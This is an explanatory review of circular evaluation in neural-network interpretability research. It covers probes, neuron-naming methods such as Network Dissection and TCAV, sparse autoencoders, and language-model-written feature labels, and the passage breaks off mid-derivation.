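# Circularity in interpretability research: when the researchers who apply a method also set its concepts and labels

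## How an interpretability claim is tested, and where the test can become circular

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers write the network's learning procedure but not what it learns, which is stored in a very large collection of undocumented numbers. A researcher who claims to know what some of those numbers do (this part detects sarcasm, that part stores capital cities) needs a way to check the claim. Very often the same researcher has also picked the concept, written the labels that count as correct, and decided what score counts as proof. An evaluation is circular when its standard comes from the same choices it should check, so that a wrong choice would not lower the score. This matters because safety researchers hope to use such claims to detect deception or hidden aims that a model's outputs do not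 show.

### A direction that means "legal text"

A researcher studying a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, might report that a certain direction inside it means "legal text". The claim is about activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. At a given layer, the activations for a passage x form a list h(x), which has thousands of entries in a large model and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction φ is a second list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the projection φ·h(x), a single number that measures how far the activation lies along φ. In its simplest form, the claim is that this number is high for statutes and contracts and low for recipes and football reports.

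Researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons, but they kept finding neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, so they turned to directions that span many neurons. They call a direction that stands for one concept a feature. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two tests for a feature. Its strength must predict the concept, and changing it must change the behaviour connected with the concept. A direction that passes both tests may still be only one of several structures in the model related to that concept.

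Researchers can find φ in several ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. The researcher labels each passage legal or not legal, fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h(x) + b is positive for the legal ones, and uses w as the direction φ. A cruder method takes the average activation over the legal passages and subtracts the average over the rest. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, needs no labels during training. But its features have no names, so someone must look at the passages where a feature is strongest and choose a name such as "legal text".

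A high projection shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher intervenes on h. Steering replaces h with h + αφ, where α sets the strength of the push, and the researcher checks whether a letter to a friend turns into a contract. The researcher can also subtract the part of h that lies along φ. If the model then gets worse at continuing real contracts, it probably relied on that part; if nothing changes, another pathway may have carried the same information. A more ambitious explanation describes a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that together carry out one task, such as recognising an opening clause and raising the probability of "hereinafter". Researchers want such an explanation to be faithful, which means that it matches what the network computes and doesn't only sound plausible.

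### Vocabulary, labels and justification

By this stage the researcher has chosen a vocabulary, a set of labels and a justification. The vocabulary is the set of concepts that an explanation may use, which here included "legal text" but perhaps not "stiff official prose". The labels mark the passages to which the concept applies. The justification is the metric, threshold or argument the researcher uses to call the direction a good one, such as 90% accuracy or a visible effect of steering.

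*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) breaks every interpretability method into a similar set of parts: the questions an explanation has to answer, the class of explanations the method admits, and the measure of error. Labels enter with the questions rather than as a separate part, since somebody must decide the right answer to "is this passage legal?" Under this scheme, a researcher can still choose the parts so that a favoured explanation comes out best. The paper's remedy is for researchers to report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption and not as a finding.

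Disclosing the researchers' choices does not show whether the score could have revealed a bad one. Readers can check this by asking whether a wrong choice of vocabulary, labels or justification would have lowered the score.

An interpretation can often pass a test of its predictions even when its concept is wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" needs a grammatical gender, and toy training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron drives the choice of the masculine article. The model is biased if that neuron represents "doctor", because it is then inferring gender from profession, but not if the neuron represents "male". On this data both interpretations make identical predictions, so either would get a perfect score. Only sentences about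 women doctors or men in other jobs could show which one is wrong. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to tests for things such as personality that nobody can verify directly.

Wrong labels can go undetected in much the same way. Suppose a researcher labels a passage as legal whenever it contains "shall" or "hereby". A probe trained on those labels learns to detect the two words, and it scores well on a test set labeled by the same rule. Barez and colleagues recommend a standard precaution called a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If the real probe scores 95% and the random-label probe 90%, the probe is flexible enough to learn nearly anything and the 95% means little. But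 the subtraction doesn't expose a mistaken labeling rule, because the presence of "shall" or "hereby" is a real pattern in the text, and a probe that learns it will score far above one trained on random labels.

A good score on a metric can fall short of establishing the claim. If steering along φ produces contracts, the result fits the label "legal text", but it also fits "official prose", since contracts are both. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow a distinction from econometrics. A validation metric records what changed when the researcher intervened, while identification assumptions are the conditions under which that change singles out one mechanism. They describe a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which activating the apparently correct direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect. They conclude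 that "validation is not identification". They also audited ten well-known papers and found none with a section on its identification assumptions. Five treated a validation metric as causal support, three did so in part, and the two that kept validation and identification separate were both critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu picked those ten papers by hand, so their counts can't be used as estimates for the field. An extension to 30 papers again found no dedicated section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and they agreed on how much a paper disclosed in only 57% of cases. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also found a problem when it compared the causal strength of papers' claims with what their methods can establish. It found that 47–54% of claims were overstated, depending on how conventional phrases were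 coded. That count relies on the wording of claims without adjusting for caveats elsewhere, so a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract and a note in its discussion that others may exist scores the same as one with no such note.

Choosing a concept is not circular in itself. Every science has to ask about something, and a researcher who asks about legal text rather than cookery has not yet distorted any result. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses a bar chart to show where circularity begins. An experimenter's assumptions can harmlessly determine which bars appear on the chart, but the heights of the bars should depend only on the data. In the worst case, the assumptions also determine the heights, whatever the data. More commonly, the data still affect the result, but the assumptions distort it to some degree.

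Labels can also be more or less independent of the researcher. If the researcher labels passages after seeing which ones score high on φ, the labels provide almost no check. A colleague who applies the researcher's written rule avoids the temptation to fit the labels to the scores, but the labels still depend on that rule. A lawyer who has seen neither the rule nor the activations removes that dependence. A court registry's records are better still, because the documents were sorted before anyone thought of the experiment, but they show only where a document came from, and someone must still decide whether a leaflet on tenants' rights is legal text. In the strict sense, independent ground truth is a correct answer that depends on neither the method under test nor the judgement of the people who apply it. It is rare for human concepts, so some researchers build a known mechanism into a model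 and then look for it.

### A thousand random directions

Some arithmetic shows which errors fresh data can expose. Let the researcher have 20 passages, each labelled legal or not legal, and draw 1,000 directions at random. Each direction gives a verdict on each passage, and since the directions have nothing to do with law, treat every verdict as the toss of a fair coin. The probability that one direction matches at least 15 of the 20 labels is the number of ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 matches, divided by the number of all possible outcomes:

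(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0207

Among 1,000 directions, about 21 will match at least 15 of the 20 passages by luck, and there is about a 72% chance that at least one will match 17 or more. A researcher who chooses the direction with the highest score and reports its score on those same passages can announce 85% accuracy for a direction that means nothing, because the score was the reason for choosing it.

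Testing on 20 fresh passages should eliminate nearly all of the 21 lucky directions. Each matches 10 labels on average and again has a probability of 0.0207 of matching at least 15, so the expected number that succeed twice is 0.4. Fresh passages are even more necessary when a probe is trained, because training searches through far more than 1,000 directions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that in a space of 100 dimensions a flat boundary can always separate 100 data points into their two classes, even if both classes come from the same distribution. With thousands of dimensions and only 20 passages, a probe can fit any set of labels.

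Now return to the rule that counts a passage as legal if it contains "shall" or "hereby", and suppose that φ responds to exactly those words. The researcher gathers 200 fresh passages. Their true origins, which the researcher does not look up, are these:

| | From a legal source | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "shall" or "hereby" | 60 | 40 |
| Contains neither word | 30 | 70 |

φ matches the rule's labels on all 200 passages. It would score 100% again on another 2,000 passages, or in another laboratory, if the same rule supplied the labels. When the documents' origin determines the labels instead, φ is right on 60 + 70 = 130 passages, or 65%, because it classifies prayer books and engineering standards as law and misses judgments in plain English. This 35-point difference shows up only when the labels come from a source other than the rule, no matter how many passages are tested.

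### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call the first of these errors, selecting and testing on the same data, double dipping, and their experience with it is the closest precedent for interpretability. Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured how much it can distort results, using brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in another. From one brain region, the team kept the voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They split the scans into a training half and a test half only after this selection. A simple classifier could then tell from the activity which task a person was doing and which category of object was on the screen, each with over 90% accuracy.

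The team had set aside half the scans for testing, but they used all the scans, including the test half, to choose the voxels. When they fed random numbers through the same steps, the accuracies were just as high. Once they chose voxels with data independent of the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, which was 50%. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category dropped to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The original analysis had not distinguished the task result, which was an artefact, from the category result, which was real but inflated.

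Of the 134 brain-imaging papers of this type that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted number. They do note an incentive for circularity, because it is "the error that beautifies results" and attractive results are easier to publish.

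Independent data correct double dipping because the error comes from noise, which differs from one sample to the next. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, offers a wider definition that also covers errors that remain with fresh data. On this definition, an analysis is circular if a researcher gives a model a test it could hardly fail and then treats the pass as evidence for the model. Rubinov distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, in which a researcher compares a new idea with a rival too weak to beat it. As an example, Rubinov invents a property called cosmicity, the resemblance of a system to the universe. Brains have a lot of it because they contain billions of nested, interacting elements, and a comparison with a model that omits the known structure of neural circuits will always find cosmicity significant.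 Rubinov estimates that more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience made this kind of mistake over a decade.

The same error is easy to make with the legal-text direction. It will easily outperform a random direction, and it will also outperform a direction found by the same method in a network with random weights, a null model that has learned nothing. Comparing it with a direction for official prose or for long sentences is the test that could count against the claim. Rubinov relates this to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, which holds that data are poor evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of finding the claim false.

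### Calls for testable claims

Interpretability researchers were asking for stricter tests well before the present methods existed. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that evaluation in the field largely rested on "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse models, and then present a method that produced better models of that class. The scores in such a paper would be the same even if sparse models were no easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three types by how much they involve people: tests with experts using an explanation in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses; tests with lay people on simplified tasks, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation of it; and formal proxies that involve no people. They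 wanted researchers to use proxies mainly after human experiments had validated them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that researchers had come to rely on attractive pictures instead of hypotheses. Their main example was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had shown in 2018 that many saliency methods produce nearly the same map even after researchers reset all the network's weights, and that the maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right regardless of what the network was doing.

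Leavitt and Morcos also showed how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step. The claim that selective neurons (neurons that respond to one feature) are "the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to refute. The claim that such neurons exist can be refuted, but confirming it would reveal little about whether they matter. A better hypothesis is that removing them lowers accuracy. The strong version is that removing them lowers accuracy on inputs that contain the feature, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity, and Leavitt and Morcos compare this with a rival hypothesis about directions that run across many neurons. For the legal-text direction, a strong hypothesis might be that removing φ harms predictions on contracts more than on recipes, in proportion to the projection, and that it harms predictions on contracts more than removing a direction for official prose does.

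The standards that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2026 continue this line of thinking. An interpretability claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some intervention could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them includes holding on inputs unlike those that suggested it. It should also be predictive, stating beforehand what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried. They rate four families of methods against these standards, using summary judgements rather than measurements, and find none that clearly meets all three. Probes do best on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weighs each word of its input, fail all three.

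Of the three standards, prediction best separates rival concepts, because "doctor" and "male" give different results only on sentences outside the original data. But none of the three settles who supplies the labels. The researcher with the "shall" rule could predict that φ will agree with the rule on at least 95% of passages from a new collection, invite others to refute the prediction, and be right on that collection and the next, even though φ still classifies prayer books as law.

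## Naming neurons in image models from a fixed list of concepts

Researchers who studied image classifiers in the 2010s often didn't need to write their own labels, because other teams had already outlined and named the objects in tens of thousands of photographs. The labels existed before the researchers used them, so nobody could have tailored them to a particular neuron. But they covered a fixed list of concepts, and a method that has to choose from that list will assign a neuron one of its concepts even when the right one is missing.

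### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) named neurons in convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. Each neuron produces a coarse map of the picture, with high numbers where it responds strongly. The team merged several existing image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, so Broden records which part of a photograph is a lamp and which part is black.

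The method runs every Broden image through the network and collects the neuron's maps. It sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, enlarges each map to the size of the photograph, and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares the marked pixels with the labelled pixels for each concept, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images:

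IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04, and if several concepts qualified, they kept the one with the highest IoU. This threshold is low. Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 2,000. An overlap of 116 pixels gives an IoU of 116/2,884 ≈ 0.0402, which makes the neuron a lamp detector although 88% of its marked region lies outside any lamp. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks, and the team mainly wanted the ranking.

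One of the team's experiments could easily have undermined their method, because earlier work had found single neurons no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons. The team replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with 256 random mixtures that carried exactly the same information. The method then found detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. If it could attach a plausible name to anything, it would have found as many concepts in the mixtures as in the neurons.

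Human raters tested the names by looking at the image patches that activated a neuron most and judging whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons in the last convolutional layer that people had already managed to describe, raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of people's freely written descriptions. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the first layer's poor result to Broden, whose colours and textures could match good descriptions for only a minority of the neurons there. They also warned that a neuron matching an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. One neuron in another network, for example, responded to both horses and dogs.

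### Concepts defined by example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users bring their own concepts. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts with a set of pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. A probe learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer, and its direction becomes the concept vector v. The method then takes pictures of a class, such as zebras, and calculates whether a small push along v would raise the network's score for that class. If h(f(x)) is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations f(x), the sensitivity for picture x is the directional derivative

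S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for nine in ten of those pictures.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one layer this eliminated "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras. But a stable score shows only that the example pictures share something the network uses, which may not be what the user had in mind. When the team trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. The "CEO" vector apparently reflected suits and ties. The team recommended sorting pictures this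 way to find biases in the example pictures.

They also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption printed on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could then learn from the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured accuracy on photographs without captions, a test that doesn't involve concept vectors. For cabs, all four networks had relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture the higher score. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate without captions, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps of the same networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

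This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two concepts correctly. But the experimenters had put both concepts in the data, so they didn't test what happens when the user fails to think of the concept that matters.

### A neuron that responds to pets

By the 2020s researchers were scoring neuron names in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that 19 existing methods fit one scheme, which they call NeuronEval. Each method computes a score from two vectors. The activation vector a lists how strongly the neuron responds to each input, and the concept vector c lists whether each input shows the concept, according to a labelled dataset, human raters or a model.

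For the simplest scores, both vectors contain only ones and zeros. Then a·c is the number of inputs that activate the neuron and also show the concept, |a| is the number that activate the neuron, and |c| is the number that show the concept:

recall = a·c / |a|

precision = a·c / |c|

IoU = a·c / (|a| + |c| − a·c)

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so recall is the share of active inputs that show the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. Some other papers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept.

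Their example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds to the first three and not to the others, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Four candidate names get these scores:

| Name | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
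| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "pet" has the same recall as "animal", which is too broad, and the same precision as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above the other labels.

The paper's example has "pet" on the list, but it is easy to extend by deleting that word. The neuron, the pictures and the other three rows stay the same. "Dog" now has the highest IoU, at 0.67. "Animal" still has perfect recall, and "dog" still has perfect precision. No number in the table shows that the right word is missing. An IoU below 1 doesn't show it either, because a dog detector that fires on one cat by mistake would have exactly the same activation vector and scores. Real neurons also hardly ever come near 1. Under the rule in Network Dissection, 0.67 is more than sixteen times the IoU required to name a neuron.

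La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, found the same problem in a real network. Their compositional explanations join up to three listed concepts with AND, OR and NOT. This helps when the list contains the parts of the missing concept, as in the pet example, where "dog OR cat" would get an IoU of 1. But one neuron in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, and the list had neither. The best match was "trade name" and its synonyms, with an IoU of 0.093. The score rose after the researchers added the missing words, which was possible because their method uses a segmentation model to outline any concept a user types in. They found the gap by looking at the pictures, because a score of 0.093 was ordinary for that network and did not reveal it.

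Adding words to the list makes a chance match more likely, as with the 1,000 random directions, so a new word needs a test on fresh images. Still, gaps in the list seem to be common. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed new words. For 25% of neurons on average, one of these words activated the neuron more strongly than anything from the starting list of 1,000 object classes. One neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

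### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests for metrics. Both start from a neuron and its correct concept. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the concept's labels to imitate a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept's label to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, to imitate a name that is too broad. A reliable metric should give the altered labels a lower score. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ideal ones.

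Only five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed to detect the extra labels for any neuron. Showing people a neuron's most activating images and asking whether a name fits, as Bau and colleagues did in earlier work, amounts to measuring recall alone. Raters who never see the inputs that leave a neuron inactive can't tell when a name like "animal" is too broad.

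Most of the other failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 images out of 10,000 and its name fits exactly those 10. Deleting half of the concept's labels makes the name wrong about 5 images. This lowers its accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a drop to count, but lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.5.

Another comparison used neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier, each of which stands for one class. A metric did well if it consistently gave correct names higher scores than incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. Because the training task had already fixed the correct names, this comparison tested the metrics against independent ground truth and gives researchers a solid reason to prefer some metrics to others.

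None of this tests whether the vocabulary contains the right concept. The label tests begin with the correct concept and damage its labels, and the comparison on known neurons uses a list that always includes the correct name. They measure whether a metric scores the right word higher than a wrong one when both are available. IoU passes both label tests but still names the pet neuron "dog" when "pet" is removed from the list. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

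### The same neuron with two sets of labels

Replacing the list of concepts can show how much it influences the names. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, using a different one of Broden's component datasets each time. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names. Neuron 239 was named "pool-table" with one dataset (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with the other (0.171), both above the 0.04 threshold. The name chosen with one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which is evidence against the explanation that these neurons respond to both concepts.

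The two collections differ in their pictures as well as their words, so this result doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary. Ramaswamy and colleagues also made a comparison with the words held fixed, training TCAV vectors on each collection for 32 concepts that appear in both. The vectors separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it quite well, yet the two vectors for the same word were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (identical directions would give 1). The team suspected that this was because the collections show different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Whatever the cause, two users who test "dog" with different collections are testing different directions.

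They advise choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data. When La Rosa and Gilpin instead named neurons in a bird classifier using photographs of rooms and streets, one of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. Names from a vocabulary made for birds averaged only 0.077 at the same level of activation. The neuron may well respond to pool tables, but that does little to explain how the network tells birds apart. People who rated the names from 1 to 5 found the two sets about equally well aligned with the highlighted regions (3.17 and 3.32), but gave the names from the room and street photographs 1.51 for relevance and the bird names 4.30.

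A concept can also be on the list, and fit, without having the role that an explanation gives it. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, toilets should be easier for it to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained probes for Broden's concepts and compared their performance with the scene classifier's performance on its own classes. On a measure of precision adjusted for how common each item is, the median concept scored 7.6% and the median class 37.5%. "Bathroom" scored higher than all five of the concepts that one method used to explain it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the scene classifier had been trained to recognise its classes, while the concepts were only probed from its existing activations. The results are still evidence against the simple view that the network builds its classes out of these concepts.

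Long lists are also harder for people to use. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 125 participants spotted 72% of the listed concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32. When they guessed the network's output from four options, they were right about 64% of the time however many concepts they had, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should use at most 32 concepts. That limit rests mostly on participants' preferences, as 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64, but nobody tried to work with more than 32.

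### Explanations made of random concepts

Some methods avoid the list by automatically extracting concepts from the activations as unnamed directions. They explain a class with several directions, each weighted by its importance. Researchers check such an explanation by using it to reconstruct the network's output, and nearly every new method has come with its own measure for this check. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja tested three of these measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance.

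Kumar and Ahuja worked on the final layer of an image classifier, where the output is a weighted sum of the activations, so the layer's own weights explain it perfectly. They then made a worse explanation by replacing the importance weights with random numbers, and a worthless one by making the directions random too. Any sound measure of explanations should rank the three in that order.

The measure that came with ConceptSHAP, an earlier method, ranked the worthless explanation above the perfect one. In its usual form, the output it reconstructed from the perfect explanation agreed with the network's top choice 9% of the time, compared with 98% for the worthless one. This measure trains a small extra network, with about a million parameters, to do the reconstruction, so a high score may reflect that training instead of the explanation. Another measure ignores importances, so it gave 100%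 to both the perfect explanation and the one with random importances. Only SURF, the measure that Kumar and Ahuja propose, got the order right. It multiplies each concept's activation by its importance, adds up the results, and compares the output with the network's over all classes. The share of probability on the wrong classes was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 with everything random.

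On the same classifier, the best of seven published methods misplaced 0.195 of the probability. A popular one, CRAFT, misplaced 0.878, about as much as the worthless explanation, even though it agreed with the network's top choice 91% of the time. A researcher who reported only that agreement would have missed the error.

The standard here is the network's own output, which neither a method's inventors nor their labels can influence. But the approach works only at the final layer, where the perfect explanation is known, and it tests directions and weights without their names. If someone labeled the "bicycle" direction "wheel", every score would be the same. Researchers facing the same naming problem in language models have increasingly given up fixed lists. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this shift to the worry that such lists miss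 concepts a model has learned for itself, and to the arrival of language models that can write descriptions from scratch.

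## Language models that write and grade the labels of features

A language model can describe a feature in any words, so a feature no longer gets the wrong label because the right concept is missing from the researchers' list. This suits sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which can have tens of thousands of unlabeled features. But the descriptions still need to be checked, and researchers usually use a language model for that too.

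### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list z, with one number for the strength of each feature:

z = f(W x + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of offsets, and f sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset c:

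x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, for using many features at once. Some newer designs enforce sparsity directly. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature is set to zero. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from its first few features alone, which encourages those features to represent general concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. In their setup, x has 2,304 entries and the SAE has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time in the main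 comparison.

This procedure doesn't refer to meaning, but researchers hope that the directions will correspond to concepts. They base this hope on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction and using only a few at once. Training relies on this hypothesis but doesn't test it. Researchers usually measure success by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. This share can be high even if the network doesn't use the SAE's directions.

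### Writing a label and grading it

Bills and colleagues introduced the standard labelling procedure in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to neurons, and other researchers soon adapted it to SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the network and keep the passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short label.
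3. Give a language model the label without the activations, and have it predict how strongly the feature responds to each word of a passage.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

Suppose a feature responds to a line from a tenancy agreement as in the first row below, and the grading model makes predictions from two different labels:

| | The | tenant | shall | pay | the | landlord | Correlation |
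|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "legal duties" | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Predicted from "the word 'shall'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Both labels do well, although they make different claims about the network, just as "doctor" and "male" did for the translation neuron.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used two less computationally demanding tests that Paulo and colleagues had proposed in 2024. In detection, the grading model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those words activated the feature. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct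 example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect grading scores 1. Korznikov and colleagues used a version of detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 passages, and a separate instance of the same model then sorted 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. Their score is the share it sorted correctly.

These tests check the grader's answers against the feature's own activations, which neither language model can change. A wrong label can therefore lower the score, so the test is not circular in that respect. But the writer and the grader are often the same model, so they share a vocabulary and its gaps. A feature that the model has no words for will score badly, however consistent it is. A label can also give the grader a good enough cue while misleading a human reader.

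Among the features that Heap and colleagues list, a fuzzing score above 0.9 did not guarantee that the label was right even about the letters involved. One feature of a trained network has the label 'words starting with "Re"', often indicating repetition or renewal, and scores 0.961, but the passages listed for it contain names such as Kreep, Kreikas and Kreiger. In a network with random weights, a feature that responds to the end of "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted" has a label about the letters "ol" and scores 0.926. Perhaps recognizing that the feature responds to word fragments was enough for a high score, since incorrect marks would often fall on whole words.

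A high score shows that the feature's activity is regular enough for a short phrase to help predict it, but not whether the network learned that regularity in training or uses it for anything.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on learning. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Like nearly all current language models, these are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers called its embedding.

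The team compared the trained networks with three random versions. The first was the network before training. In the second, the team replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, the team also fed the trained network new random numbers for each token, so that a word such as "record" had a different input each time it appeared. They trained TopK SAEs on many layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and graded the labels.

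In the largest network, the curves of fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest networks, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separate trained from random networks with a single layer. The paper gives the average scores only as graphs, but lists individual features drawn at random, including ten per version from layers 0 to 16 of the largest network. The scores of these ten average 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for random weights with trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Six of the ten trained features and five of the ten random ones score above 0.9. Ten features are too few to measure the gap, but they show that a single high score is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

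A random network produces features that are easy to label because it still processes the same token in much the same way each time. The token "record" always enters as the same list of numbers, and the random layers scramble that list without erasing it, so an SAE can learn a feature for that token. One such feature responds almost only to "record", and its label, which names that word, scores 0.969. In the control, where a token no longer had a consistent embedding, scores fell to chance, which supports this explanation.

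Some algebra shows why scrambling does so little harm. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives

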